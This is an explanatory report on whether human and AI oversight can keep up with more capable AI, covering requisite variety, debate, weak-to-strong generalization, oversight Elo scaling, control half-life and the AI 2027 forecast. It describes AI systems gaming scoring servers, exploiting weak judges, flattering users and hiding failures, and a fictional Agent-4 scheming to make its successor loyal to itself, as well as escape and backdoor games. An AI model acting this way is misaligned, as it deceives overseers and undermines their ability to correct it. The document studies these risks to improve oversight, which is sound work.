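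Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Yampolskiy thinks the best we can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake. His worry about small risks is reasonable if a failure would be permanent. But a safeguard that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be worth having, even though it provided only partial safety. Proving that the chance can never reach zero would not establish how large it is.

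### Does growing variety defeat a fixed overseer?

Another impossibility argument comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organisations. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, the number of responses a regulator has limits how many different disturbances it can correct. Suppose eight different disturbances can strike a system, each needing its own correction, and the regulator has only two responses. Even with the best choice of responses, at least four different outcomes remain possible. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the general rule as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R), where V(E) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator and V(E′) that of the outcomes. With variety measured in bits, the minimum in the example is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

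Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies that run large numbers of AI agents. The variety of the agents' behaviour grows very fast as a company adds agents, tools and autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. Unaided human oversight therefore "fails mathematically, not managerially". They add that companies that automate agent deployment will reach this point sooner. Unlike the halting argument, this one gives a reason why later systems should be harder to oversee.

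Ashby's bound assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if they meet the same response. Where they lead to the same outcome, a regulator can ignore the difference between them, so they need not be counted separately. Suppose an AI agent has access to a bank account and can think of a million ways to steal from it. If the bank enforces a limit of £100 a day, that single response holds the agent to £100 a day whichever way it chooses. A cleverer agent with a billion plans would do no better unless one of them got round the limit.

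Telukunta and colleagues accept the principle, since they define the relevant variety as behaviour "requiring regulation". Showing that agents can do more things is therefore not enough, because an agent that learns a thousand new ways to word a report has more variety but may need no more oversight.

Their formula requires that H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is that of the agents, and H(A|O) is what remains uncertain about the agents once we know the state of the oversight system. If these are the standard measures from information theory, every overseer meets this condition, even a useless one, because the right-hand side is the information that the overseer's state carries about the agents, which can never exceed H(O). Their simpler condition is that human variety multiplied by some engineered gain must at least match agent variety. This condition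 can fail, but applying it requires measuring both varieties on the same scale.

The paper's remedy is to raise this gain with summaries, automated sorting of alerts, and AI assistants for the human supervisors. Companies can also reduce the agents' variety by limiting which tools they can use. The argument is therefore against *unaided* human oversight. Even if it is correct, it does not prove the strong claim, because it does not rule out raising the gain as the agents multiply.

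Volume is a more convincing reason to expect a fixed team to fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that disturbances differ in size and frequency as well as in kind, and gives the example of a heating system that cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard. The system responds in the right way but lacks the capacity. Human reviewers can have the same problem. A team that can read 200 alerts a day will see every alert from 10 agents that each raise 20 a day. If the company runs 500 such agents, the team will see only one alert in 50, even if the agents are no more intelligent than before.

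A more intelligent AI adds to the relevant variety when it behaves in new ways that the old responses do not cover, such as making a misleading argument that needs a different rebuttal.

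## Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one, and so on up the chain?

The impossibility arguments leave open how often a weaker overseer catches a stronger system in practice, which researchers can try to measure. *Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, explained that the subject was awkward to study because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Many experiments therefore use a small AI model in place of the human overseer and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

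*Nested oversight* joins such methods into a chain. People check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI helps them check the next generation, and so on. The overseer improves at every step, so a chain is not a fixed scheme. If a single unchanging overseer loses more often as AI improves, that supports the middle claim, about fixed schemes. The strong claim, about updated schemes, is supported if chains fail as well.

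### Getting help from the stronger system

Most of these methods make the stronger systems do part of the checking. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The judge may be unable to work out the answer alone but able to follow an objection once one of the AIs raises it. *Iterated amplification*, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines it, builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. For example, a person who cannot assess the design of a whole bridge might be able to assess an AI's answers about each joint, and the combined answers could then train an AI to assess whole bridges.

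Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it, roughly like a person asking a chatbot for advice. When experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than after a debate.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Another approach is to accept that the supervision will be poor and measure how much a strong model can learn from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model's score and the larger model's score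 with correct answers was closed by training on the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60 per cent, and the larger model scores 90 when trained on correct answers and 75 when trained on the small model's labels, it has closed half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was only as good as GPT-2, a model four years older. A training method that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers raised that to nearly 80 per cent. But when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. This was the most worrying result, because developers use such predictions to steer their models.

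A student model can become more accurate than the teacher whose answers it learns to copy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that improves from 60 to 75 per cent accuracy by learning from a teacher with 70 per cent, and suggests that this happens because the two models know different things. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other theories, such as that the student has greater capacity or that training stops before it has absorbed all of the teacher's errors. Consistent with the last theory, Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to imitate the teacher's mistakes.

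The same researchers also tried a chain, in which the small model taught a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the largest. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, helped only slightly in early tests on language tasks, and did nothing for predicting people's preferences. In chess, students recovered over 40 per cent of the gap in performance in some cases where it was small, but almost nothing when the teacher was very weak, so several small steps worked better than one big one. On the other tasks, wider gaps did not reduce the share recovered, so there was little to gain from smaller steps.

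Burns and colleagues noted that their set-up may have been too easy in two ways. Their models had learned from human writing, so they had already seen human-level answers to many of the questions, and nobody can show a superhuman model superhuman answers in the same way. A future model may also be much better at predicting what its human supervisors would say, which would make their mistakes easier for it to learn.

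By 2026, AI systems were doing this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, but their second-best worsened the results on coding.

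The details make this less encouraging as a way for oversight to keep pace with AI. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the AI researchers could submit unlimited attempts to a server that held the correct answers and scored each one. People overseeing a superhuman system would have no such server. Some of the AI researchers also tried to game the scoring, and the human researchers had to disqualify those entries. When the team tried one of the better methods on a full-sized commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

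### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

The students in these experiments were not trying to mislead anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied contests in which one side was. They took up to 14 language models, had each play both the overseer and the opponent trying to get past it, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

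p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer has an even chance of winning a contest against a system with the same rating. It wins 9 per cent of contests when it is 400 points behind and 91 per cent when it is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues expected these ratings to follow a three-part curve as models become more capable in general. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play at all, so its skill stays flat. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the game runs out of what Grace calls headroom, and then it levels off. They tested this on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy and found all three parts, though the weakest models fitted the curve less well.

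They then ran four games meant to resemble oversight. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability did |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is defending the right answer | Judges improved; debaters did not |
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden enemy in a group of players | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
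| Backdoor detection | Decide whether somebody has hidden a fault in a program | Both sides improved, opponents faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improved; opponents mostly did not |

Greater ability helped overseers more than their opponents in three of the four games. In backdoor detection it helped the opponents more, but they started well behind, and even the strongest did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The opponents improved because stronger models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it.

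The flat results in debate and wargames are evidence against the middle claim. If stronger opponents are no harder to beat, an overseer that never improves should do as well against the tenth generation as against the first. A wide gap would then be a problem only because the overseer was weak, and developers could fix that by starting with a better one.

The flat lines have other possible explanations, however. Both sides of a debate use equally capable models, so their improvements tend to cancel out. In the wargames, a third AI narrated events and decided whether the opponent had escaped. Engels and colleagues suspect that stronger opponents won no more often because all the models used much the same strategies. A future model with new strategies might not fit the flat line.

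All four games are also far simpler than real oversight. The opponents were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and describing an escape to a narrator takes different skills from escaping. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. Chatbot ratings partly reflect what people like to read, so they measure intelligence imperfectly. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, on models that are now several generations old.

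### Does debate work with newer models?

Researchers have since used much more capable models to test whether debate, the most promising of the four games, helps a weak judge. They measured accuracy rather than Elo ratings, so their experiments do not replicate the curves.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges programming and logic problems along with a stronger model's answer. They let the stronger model defend the answer it had produced, because forcing it to defend a wrong one would make consultancy look worse than it is. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure of accuracy for three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic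 said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges did much less checking of their own after the critic responded. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that debate can fail when a weak judge defers to the critic.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They chose expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, weak judges picked the right answer 49.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. When the two models instead tried to settle the disagreement together, the figure rose to 62.1 per cent.

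Much of that improvement may not come from oversight. The experts nearly always agreed, and when they did, the judge accepted their conclusion in 605 of 607 cases. The method works because the experts are often right, and Jiang and colleagues assume they are honest. If both experts were misaligned in the same way, the judge would probably approve whatever they agreed on. For the strongest judges in the study, ordinary debate worked slightly better.

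Debate may help human judges more than it helps AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, in an experiment designed so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of a stronger AI raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most versions of the experiment. One improved from 85 to 90 per cent, and another fell from 85 to 79, though that fall could have been due to chance.

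This matters for nested oversight because people judge only the first link and AIs have to judge the rest. Even the people's 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Groups of human judges, with votes weighted by confidence, did best, reaching 65.3 per cent.

The most encouraging result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google model trained on mathematics problems while a weaker model marked its answers. The judge never changed, so this was very close to fixed oversight. Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its marks kept rising while its answers got worse. When the researchers added a critic that earned marks for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without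 debate, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the true answers.

The judge lasted because the same model produced both the answers and the criticism, so the criticism could improve along with the answers. The model started exploiting a weaker judge's mistakes sooner, but an extra round of argument made up for much of the difference. The critic also learned to exploit the judge, until the researchers limited the length of its criticism. They think this would happen by default without a limit of some kind. The experiment used problems with definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell whether an argument is true or just persuasive when there is no answer to check.

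Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could naturally come to use each generation of AI to judge the next. So far, the methods seem to have been used mostly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### What a chain adds

Engels and colleagues used their ratings to calculate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. The trusted overseer first faces a slightly stronger system. If the overseer wins, that system becomes the trusted overseer for the next contest, and so on up to the target. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every contest, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of winning each one. Adding steps makes each contest easier for the overseer but increases the number of contests it must win.

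Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, for overseers and opponents alike. The target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 400 points ahead in skill. So an overseer has a 400-point advantage in skill over an opponent of equal general ability.

- **One step:** the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time.
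- **Two steps:** each opponent is 400 points more capable, which exactly cancels the advantage. The overseer has an even chance in each contest, so the chain succeeds 25 per cent of the time.
- **Four steps:** each opponent is only 200 points more capable. The overseer wins each contest 76 per cent of the time, and the chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time.
- **Eight steps:** the overseer wins each contest 85 per cent of the time, but the chain succeeds only 27 per cent of the time.

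In general, if g is the gap in general ability, d is the gap in skill and n is the number of steps, the chain's chance of success is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n)

The overseer would lose one contest in 11 even to an opponent of equal general ability, which is why eight steps succeed less often than four. A chain of eight can succeed at most 47 per cent of the time (10/11 to the eighth power), however small the steps.

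If both gaps are 400, the overseer has no advantage. One step still succeeds 9 per cent of the time, because the overseer is still 400 points behind in skill, but four steps succeed less than 2 per cent of the time. Without an advantage, the overseer has at best an even chance in each contest, so it wins four in a row at most one time in 16. The chain does much worse than in the first example, even though the target is closer in general ability.

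A chain therefore helps only if an overseer can usually beat an opponent of its own level, and even that may not be enough. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the formula implies that two steps work better than one only if the overseer's advantage exceeds about 174 points. If the gap is under about 240 points, splitting it in two never helps, however large the advantage. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which overseers gain more from ability than their opponents do.

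Engels and colleagues estimated that chained oversight would be unreliable in all four games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in backdoor detection and 9.4 per cent in wargames. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. Estimated success fell further against stronger systems, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a survey and measurement paper from late 2026, still cites this work for the finding that oversight gets worse as the gap grows.

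These percentages deserve little weight as forecasts. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 rating points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues also calculated the odds for a chain by multiplying results from single contests, without ever running a chain.

It is also unclear what one contest corresponds to in reality. We can infer little from an overseer's success rate until we know how many attempts a misaligned AI will make and how many have to succeed. If the AI needed to get away with 20 separate acts, an overseer that caught each one only 10 per cent of the time would still catch at least one 88 per cent of the time. If the AI needed only one success and could try 100 times, an overseer that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would stop them all only 37 per cent of the time. Both figures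 assume that the attempts are independent.

### How long would control last?

Even a chain that usually works has to keep working. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which developers repeat the process at regular intervals and one failure means losing control permanently. If the risk of failure is p each time, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. They define the *control half-life* as the time until that chance falls to one half. Measured in rounds, it is

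n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

If each generation of AI is one round and carries a 10 per cent risk of people losing control, the half-life is about 6.6 generations, the point at which they are as likely to have lost control as to have kept it. At a 1 per cent risk, the half-life is about 69 generations. With a new generation every six months, 6.6 generations would take a little over three years. Releasing them half as often would double the time without changing the number of generations.

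The formula assumes the risk is the same for every generation, which seems unlikely. If the risk started at 1 per cent and doubled with each generation, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after six generations, instead of the 69 it would take at a constant 1 per cent. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each time, the chance of keeping control would level off at about 81 per cent. So the half-life depends less on today's risk than on whether developers can reduce the risk faster than new capabilities increase it.

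The formula also treats each generation's risk as independent of the others. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an oversight method works for every generation and a 10 per cent chance that it fails on the first. Later generations then add no risk, so the chance of keeping control stays at 90 per cent indefinitely. Dependence between generations can therefore make long-run control more likely than the half-life implies.

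Using AI to build and oversee its successors can also make the problem worse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of AI agents is more capable than the agents that built it and inherits their misalignment. A small fault that overseers miss in one generation could then raise the risk in all the later ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate and related methods may fail when AIs do safety research, because these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. As Drexler's critics also suggest, a second opinion from a similar model may add little.

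Developers might not know that a link had failed. In the formula, losing a contest means losing control, but in practice a misaligned system that passed its check could approve its successors while everything appeared normal. People could look for the fault themselves only if they could still follow the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that people already review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have checked it first, and that the volume of work pushes reviewers to approve it without proper checks or hand the reviewing to more AI.

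## How do takeoff forecasts use numbered generations and capability tiers?

The control half-life is counted in generations, so its length in years depends on how quickly new generations arrive. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters often estimate it by dividing the rise into *capability tiers*, or named levels of AI ability, and predicting how long AI will take to get from each tier to the next.

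AI improves fairly smoothly, so forecasters have to choose where one tier ends and another begins. They use tiers because the speed of progress depends on which parts of AI research an AI can do. A system that only writes code speeds up the coding while people still decide which experiments to run, but one that also chooses the experiments can speed up nearly all of the research. Tiers also make a forecast easier to check. "AI will replace this company's programmers by 2028" is easier to test than "AI will be much better by 2028", because people can find out whether the company still employs programmers.

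### Two earlier scales

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked AI systems against people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as people can. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. ChatGPT counted as emerging AGI, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman at its one task.

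These levels describe how good a system is but give no dates. The top level, superhuman, has no upper limit, so it covers both a system slightly better than the best human and one vastly better. The scale is therefore least informative where the capability gap could be widest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured generations by *effective compute* in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. He estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 powers of ten between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, while the models' ability rose from that of a preschool child to that of a clever secondary-school pupil. He expected another jump of roughly the same size by the end of 2027, which could produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job. Large numbers of such AIs might then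 make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

Forecasters can estimate effective compute from hardware and test results, and use it to set a timetable. But it mostly measures what goes into a model. The step from preschool child to secondary-school pupil is only an analogy for the gain in ability, and nothing guarantees that the next 5 powers of ten in effective compute will raise ability as much as the last 5 did.

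### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast built on tiers came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of an imaginary AI company, OpenBrain, in two versions with different endings. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his group is now called the AI Futures Project. The calculations behind the second half of the story are in a supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, which uses four tiers:

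| Tier | What the AI can do | Speed-up of AI research | Years humans alone would need to reach the next tier | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 times | 4 | Assumed: March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
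| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any human | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. The third tier is the superintelligent AI researcher. Measured in doublings, its lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one at the company. If the best researcher were worth four median ones (two doublings), a superintelligent AI researcher would be worth 16 of the best (four doublings).

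Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated each gap in two stages. They first estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it with no help from AI and no increase in computing power, and then how much the AI available at that point would speed up the research.

The second stage is harder than a single division because the speed-up increases along the way. Nineteen years of human research would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed, the rate at the start of the second gap, and about four weeks at 250 times, the rate at the end. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage with each step of progress, the time needed is

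T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where H is the number of years humans alone would need, a is the speed-up at the start and b is the speed-up at the end. For the second gap this gives 0.30 years, or about three and a half months. For the third, where H is 95 and the speed-up rises from 250 to 2,000, it gives 0.16 years, or about two months. Both agree with the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation. The first gap also came to about 0.3 years, after allowing a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

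The forecast therefore compresses more than a century of human research into roughly a year. This result depends heavily on H, and the 19-year figure is based on a few guesses. Suppose the field had done 10 years' worth of research when AI matched a median researcher, and needed another 5 to match the best one. The total would have grown by half, from 10 to 15. The next tier is twice as far away, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to 33.75, which takes almost 19 more years. If the first step needed 10 years instead of 5, the same reasoning would give 60 years instead of 19.

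The speed-up estimates are also rough. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run. For a superhuman researcher, they first multiplied separate gains together and got 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods, based mostly on surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. This agreement, which they called surprising, is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor came from asking eight friends who had worked at leading AI companies.

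Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged in a later note that their forecast relies substantially on intuition. Their 80 per cent interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. With ranges this wide, a reader could accept the whole method and still think a slow takeoff quite likely.

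### Agent-1 to Agent-5

The story in *AI 2027* applies these tiers to five numbered models, each of which helps OpenBrain build the next. Agent-1 is a useful research assistant. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research and trains it continuously. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Agent-3 is the superhuman coder, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and Agent-5 is far better than people at almost everything.

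Oversight gets harder with each model. People can still check much of what Agent-2 does. Agent-3 sometimes flatters its users and hides its failures. It does this less as training continues, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or just better at lying. By the time Agent-4 arrives, most of the human staff can no longer contribute much, and OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. This nested oversight breaks down because Agent-3 cannot follow much of Agent-4's thinking.

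Agent-4 is misaligned but does not try to escape. OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it appears trustworthy, so it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's rules. Researchers find evidence of this, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending it does, Agent-4 builds an Agent-5 devoted to Agent-4's interests, and humanity eventually dies out. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down, returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and develops more capable models from those.

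The plot combines several conditions for defeating a safeguard. Agent-4 has a motive, its design work lets it influence what comes next, and competition with China pushes the committee to carry on. The scenario shows that these conditions can fit into a coherent story. It is much weaker evidence that they will occur, because the writers chose when Agent-4 would become misaligned and how well it would hide it.

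The story supports the middle version of the claim more than the strong one. A fixed scheme fails in both endings, but in the second, people replace it in time because they can stop and go back a generation. An overseer who could no longer follow the current model could still follow an earlier one, provided the company was willing to give up its lead.

### Later models and moving dates

People often took the title of "AI 2027" as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They then moved those dates several times.

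AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Most of the change came from better modelling rather than new events. In particular, the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. In the new model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then acquires *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The last stage accelerates if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

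The group also replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker tier, the *automated coder*. A company with this AI would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the automated coder, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

By April 2026 forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. In August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Its August model also allowed for the time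 needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

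This revision warrants some caution. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, less than three months old, gave under a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. One of the new forecasts keeps that model but discards every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate, so it relies on the few futures that were unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Outsiders also cannot easily check the main evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

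Faster progress now also does not show how quickly AI will move through the later tiers. In *Updates from METR report*, the forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) took METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have stopped AI from helping much. The shortage could still slow research later, when far more AI labour competes for the same computers.

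The same small group moved its forecast dates years later and then years earlier within about eighteen months. A company that had scheduled its next safeguard for a particular year would have had to keep rescheduling it. Tying the safeguard to a capability tier avoids this, as long as someone can tell when AI has reached the tier and the safeguard is ready by then.

### When testing takes longer than the tier lasts

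If human researchers would need ten years to get from one tier to the next, and AI makes research 20 times faster, the next tier arrives in six months. Suppose also that a company needs nine months to revalidate a safeguard, which means testing whether it still works against the latest system and fixing any faults.

The company starts the tests on the day it reaches a new tier. Six months later, it has a more capable system and three months of testing left. When the results arrive, they apply to a system it has already replaced. If it then starts testing the newer system, it will finish in month 18. If the six-month pace continues, a system two tiers above the one it has just tested will arrive that month. By then the company will have finished two rounds of tests while three new tiers have arrived, and it will keep falling further behind.

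In this example, the tests keep up only if research is at most about 13 times faster than humans alone could manage (10 years divided by 0.75 years). The *AI 2027* story leaves much less time for testing. A nine-month test that began when the superhuman coder appeared in March 2027 would end in December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives in the story.

The company could avoid this by not using each new system until the tests were complete, but it would lose three months in every nine, which competition makes difficult. It could also test early versions of the next system, or use AI to speed up the testing. If AI made testing one and a half times as fast, nine months would become six and the company would keep pace. Some tests are already quick. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's ability on its software tasks. But finding out that a model has become more capable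 is easier than showing that a safeguard still works against it, and a safeguard that fails also has to be redesigned.

### What a tier leaves out

Capability tiers rank AI systems, but the gaps between tiers aren't equal. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, each gap takes humans roughly five times as much work to cross as the one before. The first gap would therefore test a safeguard much less than the second, so counting the tiers a safeguard has lasted can be misleading.

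The tiers measure skill at AI research, but whether a safeguard holds also depends on the AI's other skills. An AI could be a superhuman researcher and only average at lying, or the reverse. In some of Engels and colleagues' games, greater general ability hardly helped the side trying to get past oversight. The AI Futures Project calls the step in its model from research ability to general ability very rough.

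Product names are an even worse guide to capability. Companies choose version numbers for their own reasons, and a small change in the number can accompany a large change in capability. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR's report on research at Anthropic called an early copy of the same model "Model 3 Early". Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6, numbered only 0.1 above 4.5, to change one of the main assumptions in his forecast. A story can make Agent-4 exactly one tier above Agent-3, but overseers of real models have to measure each one's capabilities.

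Real models are also uneven in ability. Kelly Hong of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. METR found a similar pattern when it asked models to design new AI tests. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model with uneven abilities might count as superhuman under one definition of a tier and fall well short under another.

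This unevenness could help overseers or hurt them. Weak judgment may prevent an AI from carrying out a long deception that depends on understanding people. But models improve fastest on tasks with checkable results, and finding software flaws is one of these, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Software safeguards could therefore become vulnerable while models still seem mediocre at ordinary office work.

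### Measuring ability without tiers

METR's *time horizon* measures AI capability without dividing it into levels. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would take. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon does not mean the AI can run by itself for two hours, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than people do.

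METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been faster. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had revised his estimate of the current doubling time to four months. Newsroom America also gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot. It reports that the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer.

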